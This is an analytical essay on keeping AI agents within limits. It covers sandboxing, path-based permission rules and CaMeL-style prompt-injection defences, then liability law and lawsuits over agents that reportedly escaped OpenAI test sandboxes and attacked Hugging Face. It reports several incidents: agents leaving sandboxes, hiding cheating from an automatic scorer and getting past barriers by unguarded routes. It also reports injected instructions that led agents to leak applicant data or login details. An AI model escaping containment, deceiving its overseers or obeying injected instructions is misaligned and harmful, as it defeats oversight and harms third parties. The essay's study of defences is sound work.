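People usually loosen limits for sensible reasons. Suppose the courier's booking page moves to a new address on a Friday afternoon, and the manager gives the agent access to the whole internet until Monday. On Monday everything works, so nobody remembers to restore the limit.

Developers make similar compromises in their products. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Any fault at start-up made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent outside and kept the code the agent runs inside. Anthropic says the move had little effect on security. It also moved some add-on tools outside and left administrators to decide which to allow.

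Customers can judge such changes only if the developer describes them. Willison (2026) praises Anthropic's account but complains that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

### Permissions that are harmful in sequence

A list of allowed tools does not prevent an agent from misusing those tools. For example, an agent that tells a shop's customers when their delivery van is late needs to read the delivery schedule and send e-mail. The same permissions that let it e-mail forty customers their own new times also let it e-mail the whole schedule to one of them.

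Kaptein and colleagues express the problem as a function, π(A, P, s, Σ), which gives the probability that an action would break a rule. A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. A list of allowed tools is a special case that uses only A and the type of action in s, and returns 0 for an allowed tool and 1 for any other. Because it ignores P, it gives the same answer whether or not the agent has just read the schedule.

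Their rule against leaks does use the path. Someone labels each data source by sensitivity, and the software records the highest label among the sources the agent has read. When the agent tries to send something outside, the rule divides that label by the highest value on the scale to get a score. Suppose the shop rates its catalogue 0, a single order 1 and the delivery schedule 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. An e-mail then scores 0 if the agent has read only the catalogue, 0.25 once it has read an order and 1 once it has read the schedule. If the shop blocks everything above 0.5, the rule stops Tuesday's e-mail.

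Monday's forty e-mails do not go out either, because the agent had read the schedule before writing them. The rule depends on what the agent has read, not on what the e-mail contains. The shop needs the rule that "data from customer A should never be sent to customer B", which *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives as an example of a rule that is hard to enforce with existing agent software.

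One way to enforce access limits is to attach labels to the data itself. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it and tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second because the inventory's "sensitive" label has carried over to the report. To find out what a command does, Tether first runs it in a disposable copy of the system, and it keeps the changes only if the rules permit them.

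In tests on programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope. It also wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of legitimate runs on one benchmark and 5.0 per cent on another, partly because it treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them. Its scope excludes database queries, which it can block but cannot trace in detail, so it would need further work to solve the shop's problem.

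Some rules can be checked before the agent does anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, consider a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If software checks each step as it happens, the agent may work for a long time before it finds that it lacks approval to disconnect the computer. Their system checks the whole plan at the start and can ask the model to add the missing approval step. If a plan contains a loop, the system has to allow for any number of repetitions, so it may reject some safe plans.

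Path-based rules are also hard to tune. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all the rules, so five rules that each give a 10 per cent chance of a violation produce a combined score of 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). That could block an action that no rule would block on its own. They recommend running new rules in a mode that only records the actions those rules would have blocked. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such a rule engine.

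### CaMeL and its successors

Much of the measured evidence on limits built into an agent's design comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents an influential design called CaMeL.

CaMeL divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou and colleagues explain. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but never reads outside material. A second model extracts information from outside material but has no tools. If a customer's e-mail to the shop contains a hidden instruction to send her the delivery schedule, the planning model never sees it, so it cannot add that step. The instruction might still change a piece of data, such as the address for a reply. CaMeL therefore tags each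 piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. It measures how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two models. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 66.7 per cent of the tasks with one model and 70.8 per cent with the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 per cent with each. CaMeL still had some protection with the checks off, because its own division between two models remained in place. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way.

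The policy checks stopped very few additional attacks. In the runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. One reason is that two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack required an action that would never appear in the plan. For example, an attacker cannot easily steal money through an agent that has planned only to summarise last month's payments. The checks matter more when the plan already includes a payment and the attacker only needs to change its destination.

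Later systems have shown similar losses. Garby and colleagues report results for TypeGuard, the software built for *Language-Based Agent Control*. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two rules on an agent that already had AgentDojo's built-in defence.

| Limit added | Test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policy checks | AgentDojo banking, 16 tasks | 66.7–70.8% | 37.5% |
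| TypeGuard's policies | AgentDojo workplace chat, 21 tasks | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| Strict information-flow rule | AgentDojo, GPT-4o agent | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| Data-provenance rule | AgentDojo, GPT-4o agent | 83.7% | 62.5% |

Of the two rules in the last rows, the strict rule blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. The provenance rule checks where the data for each action came from, so an agent that has read a suspicious web page can still pay a bill if the account number came from its user. That difference alone accounted for 29 percentage points, which suggests that much of the loss comes from bad rule design.

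Garby and colleagues recovered most of the loss with their own agent, RANDORI. It tests each plan on simulated data, and a plan can specify in advance an exception that treats a particular piece of outside information as trusted. With its protection always on, RANDORI completed between 64.6 and 75 per cent of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs where they were tried. Without the exceptions, its completion rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. The researchers built RANDORI and ran the comparison system themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

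Stronger models may also lose less performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used a different benchmark and found that CaMeL's division of work between models reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They did not use CaMeL's policy checks, which would probably have increased the loss.

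The same researchers found a gap in CaMeL's protection when agents work together. They used CaMeL to protect each of two agents, one with access to a database of job applicants and the other able to send messages. The first agent passed a hidden instruction from the database to the second as part of a request. The second agent treated it as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels.

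The average of 12.9 per cent came mostly from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the limit could not improve that model's security on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that this may only mean the benchmark lacks stronger attacks.

### What the guarantees exclude

In both of RANDORI's failures, a user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about the source of data can stop the agent from paying a false bill in such a file without also stopping it from paying a genuine one. A clerk who knows the supplier might recognize that the bill is false.

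The tracking can be incomplete. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to label information that someone could infer from a step the program did not take. For example, if the shop e-mails a reminder only to customers who owe money, anyone who learns that a customer got no reminder also learns that she has paid. Software that adds labels only when it writes something will miss this information.

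These tests also involve attackers, but in most of the documented failures nobody had attacked the agents. CaMeL's division between models does not help if the planning model writes a harmful plan, although CaMeL's policy checks still apply. Sistla and colleagues' tests are closer to the documented failures because their benchmarks include agents that pursue a harmful side task while programming. But the tests assume that the agent cannot escape from the sandbox, so their perfect score is not evidence that escape is impossible.

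### The costs, and one saving

CaMeL's losses on AgentDojo come partly from tasks that its rules make impossible, such as following instructions in a file, and partly from planning before the agent has seen any data. Suppose a customer writes that her new chair has "the same fault as the last one". The shop's agent learns that it needs her previous order only after reading the message, when the plan is already fixed. A limit can also introduce mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents receive data for the wrong date or machine and carry on because the plan had no step for detecting the substitution.

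Limits can also slow an agent down. Tether runs every command in a disposable copy first, and Cowork has to start a virtual machine. Anthropic also scans tool output before the model reads it, and accepts some delay as a result. The delay probably matters little to a customer waiting for an e-mail, but it adds up for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands.

Building access limits can create new weaknesses. Anthropic reports that the standard, widely used parts of its sandboxes held, while the parts it built itself failed. Isolation also made supervision harder for some customers, because their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

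Staff may work around a limit that gets in their way. If the shop's agent cannot attach invoices, a busy clerk might lend it her own password, which bypasses every limit on its account. Many Claude Code users turned off approval requests, so people would probably also change an inconvenient technical limit if they could.

On the other hand, access limits can reduce the number of requests a supervisor has to review. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. With 84 per cent fewer prompts, a supervisor who used to see 50 requests in a session would see eight. In a later Anthropic experiment, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as requests accumulated, which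 suggests that the supervisor would read those eight more carefully. The 84 per cent figure does not measure how many harmful actions were caught.

### If an agent defeats a trusted barrier

If people trust a barrier enough to stop watching the agent behind it, they may not notice if a sufficiently capable agent gets past it. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. Some of its models have left a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic also says a tight boundary allows people to relax their oversight, and it offers a version of Claude Code's sandbox meant for running unattended.

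In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues assumed that agents do not study the rules to get around them, but called this assumption fragile. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer, so developers can no longer rely on that assumption.

Supporters of limits reply that several independent barriers, tested regularly and combined with an automatic stop, will rarely all fail at once. Suppose the shop has two barriers against leaks, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a single cause disables both once in 1,000 attempts, perhaps because a technician followed the same wrong instructions for each, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, even if each barrier's overall failure rate is still one in 100.

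The barriers also have to be on the same route, so that an agent must get past all of them to get out. If they guard separate routes, the agent can take the one with the weaker barrier. OpenAI's barriers in July guarded separate routes, so an agent blocked on one got out by the other.

The best evidence for the reply comes from an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine steps, asked it to send login details to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Its training to resist hidden instructions did not help, because the request appeared to come from its own user. A network block would have stopped the transfer regardless of what Claude believed. Cowork applies the same principle in its sandbox. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine, so they should keep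 working even if an agent takes complete control inside it.

This supports the principle but does not show how much protection it gives. None of these results measures how often two barriers fail together, or whether regular testing reduces that rate. The answer can't be assumed, because Peters-Gill and colleagues' paired agents were each secure separately but not in combination. Automatic stops can also fail, as OpenAI's did on 20 September.

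Testing can at least find barriers that do not work. Toyoda and colleagues have an agent carry out a fixed set of actions, then compare the safeguard's records with the operating system's to find actions the safeguard never checked. The furniture shop could run a simpler test with invented customers. It could switch off the mail server's block and ask the agent to send a false delivery schedule, so that only the database permissions can stop it. It could then restore the block and lift the database restrictions to test the mail server. If the shop always tests both barriers together, the first may stop every attempt and hide a fault in the second.

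## How a known failure changes a developer's liability

Testing a barrier also has legal consequences. Once the furniture shop has found that its mail server lets the delivery schedule through, it would struggle to convince a court that it had no reason to expect a leak. The same applies to the agent's developer when its own tests go wrong. The developer has more at stake, because its agent may work for thousands of shops and its tests may harm people who have never heard of the company.

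The law discussed here is mostly American, since the main lawsuits are in California. It concerns reasonable care and who pays afterwards.

### Negligence towards a stranger

Suppose an agent escapes a developer's sandbox and deletes a dental clinic's records. The clinic has no contract with the developer, so it would probably sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a harm that the law compensates.

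California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so courts there usually assume a duty unless there is good reason for an exception. The developer breached that duty if it left out a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. To prove causation, the clinic must show that the precaution would probably have saved its records, and that the loss was the kind of harm that made leaving out the precaution careless.

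It can be hard for a plaintiff to show a kind of harm that the law compensates. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to compensate local businesses for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. So a plaintiff could probably recover losses from deleted records more easily than the cost of checking whether an agent had broken in.

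Foreseeability helps a court decide whether the developer owed the clinic a duty, how much care was reasonable, and whether the loss is too remote. A developer can argue that nobody would have expected an agent to attack a dental clinic, but that argument is much weaker once any agent has escaped a sandbox. The clinic only has to show that the developer could have predicted the general kind of harm, not the exact route.

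Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. OpenAI would therefore gain little in a negligence case by showing that the staff who saw the agents' message board in May never told the people who led the response in July. For punitive damages, however, California requires clear and convincing evidence of something like conscious disregard for safety, and a senior person at the company must have taken part in it or approved it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Ford had learned of the danger from its own crash tests, and its managers had decided against inexpensive fixes.

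Causation can be easier to prove for a technical limit than for supervision. Someone suing over the Hugging Face breach might argue that OpenAI should have stopped the test run on 27 June, but OpenAI could reply that other runs had access to the same package service. OpenAI would find it harder to deny that disconnecting its sandboxes from that service would have helped, because the agents got out through it. A claimant who blames the lack of monitoring could cite OpenAI's replay, in which the improved monitors raised an alert well before the breach.

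### The Hand formula

The best-known test of whether a precaution was due comes from a case about a missing human supervisor. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had him aboard during working hours and so had to bear part of the loss. He reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

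B < P × L

Suppose isolating a developer's test systems would cost $1 million and an agent's escape would cost other people $20 million. If the developer estimates a 2 per cent chance of escape, the expected loss is $0.4 million. That is less than the cost of isolation, so failing to isolate the systems isn't negligent by this test. Then an agent escapes without doing much damage, and the developer raises its estimate to 15 per cent. The expected loss is now $3 million, so failing to isolate the systems would be negligent.

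A single failure can justify such a large increase. Suppose the developer had thought there was a 2-in-15 chance that its sandbox had a serious flaw. An agent would have a 15 per cent chance of escaping from a flawed sandbox and no chance of escaping from a sound one, so the overall probability of escape was 2 per cent. After an escape, the developer knows that the sandbox is flawed, and the probability is 15 per cent until somebody finds and repairs the flaw. If engineers repair one flaw but suspect there are others, the right figure is somewhere between 2 and 15 per cent.

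The example assumes that isolation works perfectly. If isolation only reduced the probability from 15 to 12 per cent, it would save $0.6 million, which is less than its $1 million cost. It has to lower the probability by more than 5 percentage points to be worth the cost. The restrictions that OpenAI added on 6 July were probably cheap, but agents got past them within two days, so a court might give OpenAI little credit for them.

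Better supervision can also change whether the developer has to add isolation. If spending $0.3 million on monitors and trained staff would lower the probability to 3 per cent, the remaining expected loss would be $0.6 million, and isolation would not be required as well. If supervision would only lower the probability to 10 per cent, the remaining loss would be $2 million and isolation would be required. The formula doesn't inherently favour technical limits over supervision. But a developer whose supervisors have just missed an escape will have trouble persuading a court that they will miss very few in future.

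A known failure makes the most difference when the stakes are moderate. If an escape could cost $200 million, even the original 2 per cent chance gives an expected loss of $4 million, so the developer should have isolated its systems before the first failure.

Courts seldom do this calculation. They usually ask a jury what a reasonably careful company would have done, and nobody has reliable probabilities for AI agents. The formula is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for calculating an answer.

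### Safer designs and warnings

A person injured by a product may not need to prove negligence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is an influential summary of American law that courts may follow or reject. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning does not excuse the seller if it leaves a significant danger that a reasonable design would have removed.

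If the developer could easily have made the shop's agent open only one customer's record by default, a line in the manual saying "Always open attachments before sending" is a poor defence. An approval button is harder to classify. It is part of the design but, like a warning, it protects people only if the clerk notices the problem.

The developer can argue that the alternative was unreasonable because it would have made the agent much less useful. It might cite the sharp drop in completed banking tasks when researchers turned on CaMeL's policy checks. Under the Restatement, the injured person has to prove that a better design was available. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

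All this assumes that an agent is a product, which American courts have not settled. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims about a chatbot app go forward where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling, and it concerned a chatbot rather than an agent. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in California, includes both strict product liability and negligence claims, so the case could continue even if the court decides a chatbot is not a product.

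Product liability is even less likely to cover an unreleased model under test, because it applies to sellers and distributors. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the July attack. A victim of such a test would probably have to sue for negligence.

### Duties after the sale

Many failures come to light only after customers have started using a product. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller must warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach the people in danger, whether it can assume they are unaware of the risk, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. An agent's developer can usually identify and reach these people because it has its customers' e-mail addresses.

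A duty to fix the product is less common. Under Section 11, a seller generally has to recall a product only if the government orders it, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out carefully. But California courts accept that failing to recall or retrofit a dangerous product can itself be negligent.

Carmakers resist duties to fix cars they have already sold because they have to find each car and persuade its owner to bring it in. The developer of an agent that runs on its own servers can change every customer's default settings overnight. A court that weighs burden against risk should therefore expect more of the developer than of a carmaker.

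Settlements can produce the same result without a ruling. In December 2025 the California Attorney General's Office announced a settlement under which Hyundai and Kia would install a free security update in cars that were easy to steal and compensate eligible owners whose cars thieves had damaged. Advising owners to park carefully would not have been an adequate substitute for the update.

### Repairs as evidence

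Developers may worry that fixing an agent will be treated as an admission that it was unsafe. American courts usually do not accept a later repair as proof of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was feasible if the defendant denies it. California's rule protects repairs in negligence cases, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not cover strict product liability.

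These rules protect only repairs made after the injury. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it probably could not use OpenAI's decision of 20 July to disconnect its sandboxes as proof of fault. It could use the changes of 6 July, because OpenAI made them before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. Those changes would help show that OpenAI knew of the danger. A company that repairs something after a first failure therefore gets no protection for that repair if a second failure injures someone, although it would be in a worse position if it had repaired nothing.

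### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it covers AI systems even if they run on the supplier's servers. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A court can presume a defect if, for example, the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the developer refused to disclose relevant evidence.

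A known failure can weaken two of a developer's defences under the directive. The first applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, which a developer with a record of the same failure could hardly claim. The second usually protects a manufacturer from liability for a defect that did not exist when it sold the product. The manufacturer loses this defence if it still controls the product and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that learns of a dangerous failure and leaves its hosted agent unchanged is therefore taking a considerable risk.

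Even if the directive had already applied, it would have done little for the victims of the incidents so far. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use only for work, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for a privacy breach alone, so the furniture shop's 400 customers would have to rely on data-protection law. A developer is also not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, which probably excludes most models still under test.

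### California's case against OpenAI

In the most important lawsuit so far, California has avoided the question of whether a model is a product. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, reports that the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's board and is responsible for reviewing its safety practices. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and neither claim requires it to prove that OpenAI sold a defective product.

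The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, deliberately removed their protections for testing, and ran them in an environment they could escape from. It says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. A company that ignores a sign knows about the danger, while one that misses it should have known but didn't. OpenAI's own account of the 27 June alert and the message board includes examples of both.

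California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK, which adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Without knowing how serious the incidents were or when they happened, nobody can say how many should have warned OpenAI about what happened in July. The state blames OpenAI for this uncertainty, saying the company answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

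California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Much of the state's case against OpenAI concerns the company's assurances that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the framework, such a failure could make that statement misleading.

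The nuisance claim bears more directly on what OpenAI had to do. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could answer that such tests reveal dangerous abilities before a model is released. But California objects to how OpenAI ran the tests, so OpenAI would also need to show that it could not have learned much the same in a better-isolated environment.

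Courts have disagreed about whether nuisance law applies to the marketing of harmful products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. That objection would be weaker here because OpenAI's agents were running on its own computers. A court might still think that nuisance law, which developed to deal with problems like blocked roads and foul smells, is unsuited to regulating AI research.

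### What California wants and how OpenAI has replied

California wants the court to end the alleged nuisance and prohibit further violations. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it acquired through unfair competition and give up related profits, and it seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two named defendants if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, but $2.5 billion each if it found that OpenAI had misled a million people and counted a violation for each person. The court order could matter more than the money because, according to Engadget, it would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and so require both supervision and technical limits.

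*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI's spokesperson says that the suit seems to target the company alone for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. The spokesperson also says that OpenAI has published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps are relevant to whether a court order against OpenAI is still needed, but they do not address the allegation that it should have acted before July.

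The comparison with other laboratories is a weak defence because common practice is not always reasonable. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Judge Hand held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. If the whole industry has the same problem, that may be a reason for general regulation, and it may show that no developer yet has a complete solution. OpenAI's reply could also help California show that the danger was foreseeable, depending on when the laboratories recognised it.

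OpenAI and California also disagree about who should pay for protection. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare making AI safe with improving roads and enforcing seat-belt laws, so that society becomes more resilient. California argues that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Bonta also uses a car as an example, and KPBS quotes him as saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

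California has the better argument about tests. Drivers benefit from roads and can choose a safer car, but Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's experiment. The agents did exploit two weaknesses in Hugging Face's software, so in a negligence suit, a court could reduce its damages in proportion to its share of the fault. A company with a $20 million loss and a quarter of the blame would recover $15 million.

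### What a ruling would settle

No court has ruled on California's allegations. The state pleads them "based on information and belief", the usual wording for facts a plaintiff does not know firsthand. In the latest public development, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

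A win for California would not necessarily mean that a known failure calls for technical limits. If the court found only that OpenAI had misled the public, OpenAI could comply by describing its safeguards accurately. A nuisance ruling would be more informative, especially if the court explained why monitoring alone was not enough. If the court ordered both monitoring and isolation without giving separate reasons for each, the ruling would not settle the dispute about supervision.

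The order would bind only OpenAI. A trial court's decision is not binding precedent in California, although other judges might find it persuasive. An appeal could produce binding precedent, while a settlement would probably leave the legal questions unanswered. The case also concerns tests with some of the usual protections removed, so a ruling would offer little guidance on an agent that answers customers' e-mail.

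A win for OpenAI would not prove that its precautions were reasonable, because the court might decide only that nuisance law does not apply to AI testing. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, where it would have to prove its own loss.

### What other attorneys general want

Other states have asked for stricter measures. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a demand that OpenAI immediately stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that it can do it safely. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, because in a negligence case the victim has to show that a precaution was missing.

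Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the breach, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the suit's claims, so the case could produce a ruling on the product question that California's case avoids. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a different kind of human supervision in which outsiders would watch the developer. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

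Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A court would find it much easier to check whether OpenAI had disconnected a sandbox from the internet than whether its models were aligned.

### Whether one company's failure warns the others

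On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that all five companies know there is no reliable way to control their systems. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk and on recent incidents involving several of them.

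American law gives this argument some support. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field and keep up with new discoveries about its product's dangers. An AI developer therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it never read about the Hugging Face breach. Courts also tend to require less similarity between two accidents when the earlier one is used only to show that a company had warning than when it is used to prove a defect.

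But a developer can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that its own sandbox is unsafe. In the earlier example, the developer raised its estimate of the probability of an escape to 15 per cent because an earlier escape had shown that its sandbox was flawed. A rival's escape shows only that the developer's sandbox might have the same flaw. If the chance of that is one in three, the probability of an escape is 5 per cent and the expected loss is $1 million, which equals the cost of isolation. Isolation would be required if the two sandboxes were similar enough to make the chance higher than one in three, but not if they had little in common.

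The warning justifies an inspection more clearly than it justifies isolation, which costs far more. OpenAI's disclosure prompted an inspection at Anthropic that found three incidents in about a day. A developer that read the same news and did not check its systems would struggle to defend itself if its agents later escaped in a similar way.

How much warning a disclosure gives also depends on its date and detail. On 21 July other developers learned that agents under test could break out and attack a third party. On 26 August OpenAI's technical report identified an internal package service as the route, which gave developers with a similar service a specific connection to examine. None of these disclosures could have warned anyone in May or June.

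The industry-wide argument therefore supports a duty to check, and sometimes a duty to add a particular limit. It supports the nonprofits' demand to stop all development much less strongly. Treating every disclosure as a warning to everyone might also discourage companies from publishing their failures, although courts could reduce that risk by giving credit to companies that investigate and disclose promptly.

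### The deployer's separate position

A deployer usually knows less than the developer about the model but more about the work it does. After the leak, the furniture shop knows that its agent attached the wrong file and that 400 customers could be harmed. It may not know that thirty other shops have reported similar mistakes to the developer. The developer knows about those reports but may not know that this shop gave its agent access to the whole delivery schedule.

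Reasonable care therefore requires different things of the shop and the developer. The shop can restrict the agent's account, block attachments or stop using the agent. The developer can change the default settings, retrain the model and warn other customers. If the developer clearly warns the shop and the shop ignores the warning, the shop will probably bear more of the blame for the next leak. The developer may still be liable if it could easily have supplied a safer design.

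The shop cannot shift the blame to the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind American courts and concerned a chatbot that could only give information, but the reasoning would also apply to an agent that sends email.

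A contract between the shop and the developer may decide which of them finally pays, for example by capping the developer's liability to the shop at a year's fees. It would not normally stop an injured customer from suing the developer directly, since she never agreed to it.

Under the new European directive, a deployer can become liable as an agent's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. Tightening the agent's permissions is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but giving it new tools might if they change its purpose or create new risks. The shop should therefore be more careful about expanding what the agent can do than about restricting it.

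## What statutes and regulators require

A statute can set out in advance what reasonable care requires, whereas courts usually decide this only after an accident. Most AI-specific laws require developers to plan, keep records, report failures or make human supervision possible, but let them choose their own technical limits. Most rules that require restricted access are older ones on personal data and finance, written with human employees in mind.

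### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act contains the main European rule on human supervision. Developers of high-risk AI systems, whom the Act calls providers, must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

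Suppose a college uses an agent to rank applications and write to applicants about missing documents. Deciding access to education is a high-risk use, so Article 14 would apply. The developer would have to enable the admissions officer to understand what the agent can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and overrule it. She would also need a stop button or something similar that halts the agent "in a safe state". It isn't always obvious which states are safe. If she stops the agent halfway through sending 300 rejection letters, for example, half of those applicants won't have been told their result.

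Article 14 also requires the developer to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this problem unevenly between developers and deployers. A developer might meet the awareness requirement with training and an on-screen warning, even if supervisors kept missing most harmful actions, but it would still have to show that people could oversee the system effectively.

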